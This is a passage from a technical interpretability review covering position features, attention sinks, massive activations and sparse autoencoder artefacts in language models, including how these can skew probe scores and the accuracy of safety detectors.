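The first feature has the same value at 42 and 48, but the second distinguishes them. Described alone, the first is a detector for "the middle of a line", which leaves out both the precision of the count and the fact that it continues on either side. As with position neurons, the passages that activate it most reveal little about the count. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only by testing them on text with controlled line widths. T-Tech likewise found that automatic descriptions of the position features in open models often sounded plausible but missed their role.

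In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the same fragmentation for other continuous quantities in Llama-3.1-8B, including years, temperatures and colours. The SAEs needed many more entries than the curves have dimensions. Most SAEs represented years using some entries that respond to the last digit, and so fire on every tenth year, and others that encode the decade. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this fragmentation explains several known problems with SAEs. Training twice can give different dictionaries because there are many ways to divide up the same curve. Steering with one entry often works poorly because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

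Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that an SAE can slightly reduce its loss by dividing a curve ever more finely, possibly wasting capacity that could represent rare features. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that this happened to the character count, because the features in dictionaries of three sizes covered very similar ranges. They did find some splitting. Of three features active between about 20 and 45 characters, one fires at all line widths, one fires more on wide lines and one fires more near the end of the line.

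A partial remedy is to group the entries before describing them. Grouping them by direction doesn't work well, because entries on distant parts of one curve can point in quite different directions. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups from statistics on which entries fire together or exclude each other. They still call this a workaround, because entries that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

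### Position in the sentence, the paragraph and the context

Each character-count feature is inactive on much of the line. Other dictionary entries are active on a large share of all tokens, and researchers had suspected that these "dense" entries were artefacts of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They removed the subspace of the dense entries from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense entries, but removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary entries did not have this effect. The dense entries therefore reflect something in the residual stream.

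Some dense entries track position. For each dense entry, Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto its direction over 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. They computed the Spearman correlation between the projection and the distance from each of the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. This correlation compares ranks, so it is 1 if the projection always rises with distance and −1 if it always falls. They counted an entry as position-tracking if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

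| What the entry tracks | Distance from | Where such entries appear |
|---|---|---|
| position in the sentence | last full stop | mostly before layer 10 |
| position in the paragraph | last line break | mostly before layer 10 |
| position in the context | start of the input | throughout the model |

The sentence and paragraph types are hard to separate because full stops and line breaks tend to occur together. But the paragraph type doesn't simply count from the last line break. When Sun and colleagues added line breaks as formatting within a paragraph, the pattern stayed the same in the example they show. In Haiku, by contrast, the character count starts from such line breaks. Correlation on ordinary text can't show which boundary a feature uses, so researchers have to insert and remove boundaries to find out.

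The method finds only steady trends. An entry that peaks halfway through the context and falls off equally on both sides has a correlation of zero. Gemma 2 2B could therefore have features like Haiku's, which respond to a limited range of the count, and this method would miss them. Sun and colleagues intervened on the model to test other kinds of dense entry, but not the position-tracking ones, so it's unclear what the model uses those for.

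### The remaining length of an answer

A boundary can also lie ahead of the current token, but the causal mask hides later tokens, so any signal about the end of an unfinished answer has to be a forecast. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict how many tokens remain in an answer. They compared the probes with two baselines. One always guesses the dataset's median remaining length. The other predicts the total length once, from the last token of the prompt, and then counts down by one per token.

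The results for Llama-3.1-8B, as average errors in tokens, show how much depends on the baseline.

| Dataset | Median guess | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
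| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Across all models and datasets, the probe beat the median guess in all 20 cases, but it beat the countdown by more than a token in only 13. In the other seven, reading the activations during the answer added little or nothing to the forecast made at the end of the prompt. That forecast also partly reflects surface clues. On GSM8K, a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary improved on the median guess by half as much as the prompt-end probe did.

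The probes transfer unevenly between datasets. Those trained on natural-language tasks beat the median guess for the new dataset in 29 of 44 cases, while those trained on the two artificial counting tasks did so in 2 of 28. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the counting tasks let a probe rely on any direction that happens to match the length in those tasks. For instance, when a model counts down, the number it has just written nearly determines the remaining length, but when it counts up, the relation is reversed and a higher number means less text remains.

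The published errors fit this explanation. Suppose a probe trained on counting down only reads the current number and allows two tokens per number. When Llama counts up to a random number below 300, that probe should be wrong by about 200 tokens on average. The actual error was 184 tokens, well above the 118 from always guessing the median. If this is what happened, it is a direction change.

Other failures may be milder. Merzouk and colleagues report absolute errors, which combine the effects of a shifted offset and a changed direction. Suppose the true remaining lengths are 300, 200 and 100 tokens and a probe predicts 200, 100 and 0. Its average error is 100, worse than the 67 from guessing 200 every time. But it ranks all three correctly, and adding 100 to each prediction makes it perfect. Refitting only the constant on a few examples from the new dataset would show which transfers failed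 because of a shifted offset.

The forecast also changes with content. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait" before correcting itself, and fell by 0.7 at comparable tokens. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only have learned that "Wait" precedes long passages. Adding or subtracting the probe's direction at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. The researchers did not test random directions for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to this one.

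### When these features mislead a detector

All of these features depend on position by design, but this causes errors in a detector for something else only if the detector's direction overlaps with theirs. As with index position, the count doesn't shift the average score of a probe whose direction w is perpendicular to the six dimensions of the counting curve.

A probe direction w that is unrelated to the count should be nearly orthogonal to the counting subspace. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector has on average 6/4,096 of its squared length inside any given six-dimensional subspace. The part inside has a length of about 0.04, so the count can move the score by only about 4% of the curve's size. But training doesn't choose directions at random. If the harmful examples are chat messages on one long line and the harmless ones are emails wrapped at 70 characters,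 a high character count predicts harm in the training data, and the probe may learn to use it. Wrapped harmful text would then score too low, most of all just after each line break. This offset varies along each line and repeats on the next, so a single new threshold can't remove it. Either wrapping both classes the same way before training or removing the part of w that lies in the counting subspace would prevent it.

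None of the studies in this section measured this overlap for a safety probe. The closest measurements are Song and Zhong's cosine similarities between position and topic vectors. Two random directions would have an average absolute similarity of about 0.012 in Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions and about 0.03 in GPT-2's 768. The measured overlap is many times higher than chance in Llama 2 but not much higher in GPT-2. A detector in a newer model may therefore not be perpendicular to position features, even though topic vectors in GPT-2 nearly are.

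How much long inputs matter depends on whether the count starts again.

| Quantity | Starts again at | Range in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| characters in the line | each line break | 150 characters in Haiku, 300 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| position in the sentence or paragraph | each new sentence or paragraph | within contexts of 1,024 tokens |
| position in the context | never | 1,024 tokens |
| remaining length of the answer | each new answer | 1,024 tokens |

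In a document of 100,000 tokens with ordinary short lines, the character count only takes values that also occur in short texts. Position in the context goes far beyond the values found in short texts, so a detector built on short inputs is more at risk from overlap with the entries for position than with those for character count. Text without line breaks is an exception, since many web pages and chat messages put a whole paragraph on one line. Such a line can easily exceed 300 characters, and these experiments don't show what the counting curve does at that length.

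A detector for the counted quantity itself can fail even within the tested range. Suppose the curve were a circle that takes 150 characters to go round, starting at (1, 0) and heading in the direction (0, 1). A probe trained on the first 20 characters to detect "further along the line" would learn the direction (0, 1). Its score would rise until about character 37 and then fall until about character 112, so it would order tokens backwards for half of the line. Haiku's curve has enough dimensions for one direction to order tokens correctly along the whole line, but training a probe only on short lines would not favor that direction.

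## Attention sinks and the unusual state of the first token

The features in the previous section change gradually along a text, but the largest position effect in most language models is an abrupt one at the first token. Its activations differ sharply from those of later tokens, which give it a large share of their attention whichever token it is. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the start-of-text marker. The first token can therefore dominate an attention map, an average or a probe's score even though it carries no information about the rest of the text.

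### Two discoveries

Researchers had noticed the pattern by 2019, under names such as "null attention". Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named it the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on endless text with limited memory. If a model keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out of memory. Also keeping just four initial tokens prevents this. Xiao and colleagues attributed the effect to the softmax. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful to it, and the first tokens are always available.

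*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) then looked at the residual stream of these tokens. It defined an activation as massive if it was above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at a given layer, of which at most four are massive. The massive activations always appear in the same two of the 4,096 dimensions, and the largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

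When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the model's few massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set each one to its average over 100 texts, perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. So the model needs these activations to be present, but their exact values carry almost no information about the input.

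### How the first token becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. It starts with the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, and a softmax over a single score always gives a weight of 1. The attention block therefore multiplies the token's normalised vector by a matrix M that is the same for every input:

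attention(x₁) = M x₁

Every token after the first receives a mixture that depends on the text before it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes this asymmetry as a graph in which information can flow from the first token to every later token but not back.

The fixed map M turns the first token's vector towards a particular direction s. An early feed-forward block, in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, then amplifies whatever lies along s. For a few output dimensions k, its output is approximately

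output(k) ≈ λ(k) · (s · x)²

where λ(k) is very large. Because of the square, a token with ten times the projection on s gets a hundred times the output. The affected dimensions share nearly the same s, so they all spike together and in fixed proportions. Later blocks add values hundreds of times smaller to these dimensions, so the massive activations persist until a block near the end of the model subtracts them.

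Other researchers have traced the trigger to a similarly small part of the network. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single input dimension of the amplifying block controls whether a token develops massive activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the normalisation before the block also contributes in Qwen3-4B.

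The next attention block normalises the first token's vector before computing keys, which removes nearly everything specific to the token. In Llama 2 7B, normalisation rescales the 4,096 entries to a root mean square of 1, apart from a learned scaling. The two largest entries average about 2,557 and −1,507, so the vector's length is about 2,970, and normalisation multiplies every entry by 64/2,970, or about 0.02. The two large entries become roughly 55 and −32, while an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The first token's key is therefore almost the same in every text. In many heads, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this key than to other keys, so those heads attend to the first token.

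Almost any token can develop massive activations when it comes first in the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in that position, and more than 98% developed them in each of the seven models tested. The same tokens rarely do so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were characters from scripts that are rare in the training data.

GPT-2 also develops an attention sink at the first token, but through a different mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink to the first position vector, which the first feed-forward block turns into massive activations, and to a constant that the model adds to every query. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of 40-token inputs gave to the first token.

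| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| none | 56.3% |
| erase the first token's word vector | 56.1% |
| give the first token the second position vector | 1.7% |
| remove the constant from every query | 25.1% |

In GPT-2, the token's position index triggers the sink. In a rotary model, the index cannot be the trigger, and the first token stands out because it can attend only to itself. Many models also form sinks without a constant term in their queries. An edit that removes the sink from one model may therefore have no effect in another.

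### Full stops, line breaks and "and"

The first token is not the only one with massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models by where they occur.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| first token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| first token, and the first full stop or line break | Llama 2 7B |
| first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

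According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, full stops and line breaks reach this state because they attend almost only to themselves, as the first token does. Their starting vectors are nearly parallel to the learned scaling in the normalisation step, so they are unusually large after it. Many early heads then attend from each delimiter almost entirely to that same delimiter. The heads' output is therefore close to what the token would receive if it were alone. This output turns the token's vector towards s, and the feed-forward block amplifies that vector. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of the affected tokens differ before this step but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

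This explains why a full stop can behave like a first token, but not why only the first full stop does so in Llama 2 7B. Later full stops have the same starting vector, so the text before the token must matter too.

### Why models form sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey from 2026, lists at least seven theories of sinks, many of which overlap. According to most of them, a sink lets a head do almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe one such head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. The apostrophe's value vector is the longest and the marker's is the shortest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

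*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer softmax model needs a sink for tasks in which it must respond to a trigger and otherwise do nothing. Models with more layers need at least one sink. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, can solve the same task without a sink. But softmax may not be the only cause. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Mamba, which has no softmax attention, though the attention weights in that case are a mathematical reconstruction.

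Barbero and colleagues argue that it is useful for an attention head to do nothing because this limits mixing between tokens. Every attention block averages information across tokens, and without sinks, many layers of this would make the tokens hard to tell apart. If this is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that put more than 80% of their attention on the first token was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Models of about 120 million parameters had almost no sinks when trained on 128-token texts and many when trained on longer texts.

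They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model when they left out the start marker. This evidence is weaker because some of the extra spread may come from the model malfunctioning, if Gemma was trained with the marker always in first place. In one of their own small models trained that way, leaving out the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

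Shi and colleagues instead attribute sinks to the first token's collapsed state. After one layer, its vector points in nearly the same direction for every input, and sinks appear in the next layer. When they masked some of the dimensions responsible, the sinks weakened and accuracy on several benchmarks rose slightly. This is good evidence that the collapsed state contributes to sinks, but sinks can also form without it. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) tested Qwen3 on 50 prompts. The massive activation appeared at layer 6 for every prompt, but the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40.

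Yang and Song found a broader change in the activations about two to three layers before a sink forms. When they edited this pattern after a layer had computed attention, sinks in later layers became weaker in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and stronger in GPT-OSS. The state of the residual stream therefore affects sinks, but the effect involves more than one extreme activation.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat the pairing of sinks and massive activations as a by-product of standard design choices. They trained 7-billion-parameter models that each differed from a standard model in one respect.

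| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| a bounded function (DynamicTanh) instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| a gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

Sinks remain without massive activations in the second and third rows, and in the last row massive activations grow while most sinks disappear, so neither is necessary for the other. The gate lets a head shrink its output depending on the current activation, and most sinks disappear once heads can do this. This strongly supports the idea that sinks are a way for a head to output almost nothing.

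The last row is harder to reconcile with the mixing account. If sinks mainly protected tokens from mixing over long contexts, a model trained to predict only tokens with long contexts should have more of them, but it had far fewer. The number of predictions doesn't explain the drop, since the range from 1,024 to 5,120 contains about as many positions as the standard 1 to 4,096. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mostly help with predictions from short contexts. When training included short contexts, the share of sink heads was similar for maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, so Barbero and colleagues' result on training length still fits these findings if the effect of length levels off early.

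The most likely explanation is that attention heads need a default target, and that a massive activation is a convenient way to build one in a standard model. It is still unclear whether a default helps mainly by reducing mixing between tokens.

### Newer attention designs

Model designers have tried to give attention heads a default target that isn't a token in the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned key and value to every head of a small GPT-2, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance. Some recent large models include a similar learned sink, but it doesn't always replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink absorbed much of the surplus attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The MiniMax team left the learned sink out of the final design. *Attention Sink Forges Native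 MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes the same limitation in DeepSeek-V4.

Gates have worked better. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites earlier results for a 15-billion-parameter model. A gate on the attention output cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. A gate on the values alone cut the largest activation almost as much, to 125, but left the first token with 29.7% of the attention.

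Rizwan and colleagues then trained four kinds of model with about a million parameters each. Adding a gate reduced the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, but the first token's share of attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. That difference is too small to interpret, because the share in the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% depending on the random start. In another pair of models, a new way of combining layers reduced the largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9 without lowering the first token's share.

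The training objective had a much clearer effect. A model trained to predict every token gave the first token 31.6% of its attention, while an otherwise identical model trained to predict only the final answer gave it 4.9%. Both models retrieved the answer about equally often.

Rizwan and colleagues also report that use of the context window changes independently of the sink. They hid a key–value pair at different depths in the input and asked for the value. At 768 tokens, the gated model had the smaller sink but, according to a ten-point profile, favored recent text more strongly. Its recall rose from about 22% at the start to 50% at the end, compared with 21% to 42% for the ungated model. Their summary by quarter contradicts this, with a gap between the last and first quarters of 0.2 points for the gated model and 15.2 for the ungated one. Overall recall was also only slightly above the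 25% that a model would get by returning any value in the text. The separation of sinks from massive activations is well supported, but their separation from window use therefore needs a test on larger models. Rizwan and colleagues found no published sink measurements for Kimi K3's million-token window.

### What happens to a sink as the context grows

The strength of a sink depends on context length even if nothing else changes. Suppose a head gives the sink a logit (the score that goes into the softmax) of 8 and each of the other n − 1 tokens a logit of 0. The sink's share of attention is then

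share = e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1), with e⁸ ≈ 2,981

| Tokens in view | Sink's share | Compared with an even share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 97 times |
| 1,000 | 75% | 749 times |
| 10,000 | 23% | 2,297 times |
| 100,000 | 3% | 2,895 times |

To keep 75% of the attention at 100,000 tokens, the logit would have to rise to about 12.6. It has to rise by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) each time the context becomes 100 times longer.

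Rizwan and colleagues' measurements follow this pattern, though only up to 768 tokens. In their ungated model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, while its ratio to an even share rose from about 30 to 97. They conclude from the ratio that the sink gets worse with length. But the table shows the same rise for a head whose preference never changes, so the ratio alone can't establish that the sink is getting worse. The gap between the logits would be a better measure.

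The share also fell more slowly than the formula predicts. For a single head with fixed logits, the share would drop to about 8% at 768 tokens when averaged over tokens in the same way and matched to the result at 96. Differences between heads could explain the slower fall, because a head with a very strong sink loses little of its share at these lengths.

If logits in a large model stayed fixed, heads that do nothing on short inputs would start to contribute on long ones. In the example, the text's share of the head's attention rises from 25% at 1,000 tokens to 97% at 100,000. The sink's constant value therefore contributes less, which shifts every probe score by the same amount (an offset shift). The average over the text's values gets almost four times the weight, and because this average differs between texts, it can also change the gap between harmful and harmless inputs. For the same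 reason, a guard model can give less attention to a harmful passage as the input gets longer.

A shrinking share is also a signal of context length, like the one Haviv and colleagues conjectured. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) cites work showing that some counting tasks require sinks.

### Reading attention maps and first-token features

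An attention map shows a head's weights, but the head's output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and a later name a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the name one of length 0.2, so the name contributes more to the output even though its weight is one eighth as large. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects for this. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* recommends identifying sinks by their high weights and short value vectors.

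A heavy attention weight on the first token often means that nothing in the context triggered the head. It shouldn't count as evidence that the first word influenced the answer. Deleting the first token isn't a reliable test of that influence either, because a large change in the output may only show that the model has lost its sink.

If every input begins with the same start marker, a probe at the first token cannot tell inputs apart. The causal mask prevents that token from attending to later ones, so its activation is identical for a recipe and a bomb threat. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on vision-language models that finds global information in sinks, but a sink can only hold information about its own token and those before it, so the global information must be in later sinks, such as those on image patches.

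Some models, such as Qwen3-4B, have no start marker, so the first token is an ordinary word. Its activation depends on that word, but once the massive activations appear, normalisation hides most of the difference from later layers. Later tokens may copy the word's meaning in the first few layers, before this happens. Running an excerpt from a longer document on its own gives the excerpt's first word a state it doesn't have in the full document. A probe direction that works on the word in the document may fail on it in the excerpt, which is a direction change.

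The first token can also distort scores that combine many tokens. In Llama 2 7B, a random direction of length 1 has entries of about 1/64, so the largest massive activation alone shifts the first token's score by about 40, up or down. An ordinary token with entries around 0.2 would have a score of about 0.2 in magnitude. In a mean over tokens, the first token then shifts the result by about 2 for a 20-token input but only 0.04 for a 1,000-token input, so the mean changes with length even if every other token scores the same. A maximum over tokens is worse, since the first token may have the highest score in every input.

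Many researchers avoid these problems by leaving out the first token, as Song and Zhong did, but this isn't enough for models like Mistral 7B, where punctuation and common words can enter the same state anywhere in the text. A safer rule is to leave out every token that has a massive activation in the dimensions where the model is known to produce them. This rule would still miss sinks in the models with extra normalisation or DynamicTanh, which had strong sinks without massive activations. For those models, researchers would need to use attention weights and values to identify which tokens to exclude.

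## Sparse autoencoders at the first token and past their training length

A sparse autoencoder encodes every activation with the same weights, whether it comes from token 1 or token 1,000, and gets no information about position beyond what the activation contains. The extreme activations at the first token can therefore distort the whole dictionary, and activations from positions past the length of the training texts can make dictionary entries fire on the wrong words.

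### Many ways to rebuild one direction

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. In most of these models, the massive activations described in the previous section all point along nearly the same line. That line is the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and it accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

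Their main SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep the 64 most active entries for each token and set the rest to zero. Training penalises only the reconstruction error, so any set of up to 64 entries that adds up to the right vector is equally good.

Suppose an activation has length 100 and lies exactly along the dominant direction v. One entry parallel to v could rebuild it. So could two entries that each lean away from v, if they lean in opposite directions along some perpendicular direction u.

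| | Along v | Along u |
|---|---|---|
| first entry | 50 | 66.7 |
| second entry | 50 | −66.7 |
| sum | 100 | 0 |

The parts along u cancel, so the choice of u doesn't affect the error. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, which leaves 767 perpendicular dimensions for u. If another training run produces a u at right angles to the first, its two entries have a cosine similarity of 0.36 with the original pair. Delisle and Tan require at least 0.7 for a match, so neither entry would count as the same feature.

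They found 38 to 106 such entries in each model, about 1% of the dictionary, and call them "tiles". At most 2.6% of a model's tiles had a match in another run that differed only in its random start. In five of the ten models, the dictionary also had one or two entries nearly parallel to v, and these recurred in every run.

### Why the tiles look important

Researchers often rank entries by importance, meaning how much worse the model predicts text when they set that entry to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, the most important entries were less likely than random ones to reappear in another run, even though the model's behaviour depends on them most. On average, 47 of the 50 most important entries had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Seven of the ten models showed this pattern.

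The toy example explains the reversal. Removing the first entry leaves 50 along v, half the correct amount, and −66.7 along u, where there should be nothing, so the model receives a large component in an arbitrary direction. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top entry that is perpendicular to v. In four of the affected models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole entry. So a tile ranks high mostly because other entries were cancelling part of it, and its rank has little to do with any concept in the text.

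In GPT-2 this is almost entirely a first-token effect. Tokens with massive activations made up 1.4% of the sample, about the share of first tokens in texts of that length. On those tokens, 63 of the SAE's 64 active entries were tiles or other entries partly aligned with v, leaving almost none to represent which word was there. An importance ranking for GPT-2 that includes the first token therefore mostly reflects what matters at that token. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position from the importance calculation, the share of top-50 entries with a match rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

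The problem is limited to the top of the ranking, but researchers choose entries to study from there. Over the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility are weakly positively correlated in every model.

Crosscoders, the kind of dictionary used to find the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, can have the same problem. In crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, only 3–4% of the top 50 entries had a match in another run. This doesn't cast much doubt on the Haiku features, because Gurnee and colleagues selected them by how their activation varied with the character count rather than by importance.

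### A good score can hide a large error

The usual quality score for an SAE is the share of variance it explains. Let w be the share of variance along v. The total unexplained share is then a weighted average of the unexplained shares along v and outside it:

U(total) = w · U(along v) + (1 − w) · U(outside v)

Because the SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero. Dropping it and dividing by U(total) gives

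U(outside v) / U(total) ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

If v accounts for 99% of the variance, the error on everything else is about 100 times the reported error. Delisle and Tan found this formula accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models they measured. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Variance along v | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
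| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance, by far the most of the four SAEs. But it misses a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, more than any of the others. Gemma's SAE explains the least total variance, mainly because the dominant direction hides less of its error.

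The score also changes with text length. Delisle and Tan ran a public SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths.

| Text length in tokens | Variance along v | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The SAE's error outside v falls slightly on longer texts, even though the unexplained share of total variance grows fivefold. The total changes because the extreme tokens are diluted. If each text contains a fixed number of them, a text four times as long has a quarter as many per token, and the variance along v should shrink by a factor of four relative to the rest. That ratio, w/(1 − w), is 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49 at the three lengths, falling by factors of 3.5 and 4.1. Variance explained on 128-token texts therefore isn't comparable with variance explained on 2,049-token texts,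 even for the same SAE.

### Leaving out the first token works only in some models

The simplest remedy would be to drop the first token of every text. Delisle and Tan recalculated the dominant direction's share of the variance without those tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98% | 91% |
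| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

This solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing in Qwen, where other tokens also have massive activations. Extreme tokens made up 1.9% of the Qwen sample, while first tokens make up about 1.3% of the tokens in texts of this length, so there is roughly one other extreme token for every two texts. These tokens keep the share at 99.7%.

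The third row matters in practice because skipping the first token doesn't help when a researcher runs Llama on excerpts without its start-of-text marker. The right rule therefore depends on how the text was prepared as well as on the model.

Another experiment shows how closely the dominant component follows position. Delisle and Tan measured the model's loss after replacing each token's component along v with its average over all tokens, and again after replacing it with its average at that token position.

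| Model | Unchanged | Average over all tokens | Average at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

GPT-2 and Llama rely on this component, but position alone determines everything they use from it. In Qwen, the component also depends on which tokens are in the text, so averaging it by position isn't enough.

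Many developers leave extreme tokens out when they train an SAE. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) excluded start, end and padding tokens when training Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2. Qwen Scope, a 2026 set of dictionaries for Qwen models, was trained without activations of extreme size. This protects the dictionary's performance on ordinary tokens but leaves it untrained on the excluded ones. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE this way. It was slightly better than the standard one on ordinary tokens, but its error over all tokens was 3.5 times the total variance, far worse than always guessing the average activation. In two early-layer Qwen Scope dictionaries, the error over all tokens was also above the total variance, though extreme tokens were only 0.8% of the sample. The entries that fire on an excluded token therefore provide little information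 about it.

### Taking the dominant direction out

Delisle and Tan propose to fix this by handling v separately. They subtract each activation's component along v, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output. The last step is necessary because the model relies on this component, as the Qwen losses show.

In the seven models with the reversal, the share of top-50 entries with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside v also improved, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the others. Qwen probably gained most because its standard SAE used about 27 of its 64 active entries on partly aligned directions even at ordinary tokens, compared with three in GPT-2. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's output also did 44% less damage to its predictions.

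For an existing dictionary, an option that takes less compute is to leave out of the ranking every entry whose squared cosine with v is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of entries. Of the 50 most important entries that remain, 77.5–96% have a match in another run. This fixes the choice of entries, but the hidden error remains because the reconstruction is unchanged.

The new top entries are also more useful in some models. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five entries chosen from the top 50. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with the standard ranking, but it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively, when the aligned entries were excluded. In Gemma-2-2B, which has no reversal, the rate was about 65% either way. Excluding the aligned entries also made automatic descriptions of the top entries more accurate in GPT-2,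 Pythia and Qwen, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B.

The repair hardly affects classifiers. When Delisle and Tan chose 20 entries by how well they predicted a label, such as a review's sentiment, the repair changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Choosing entries by labels seems to avoid the tiles, because a component that is the same in every text can't help tell texts apart. The problem mainly affects researchers who choose entries without labels.

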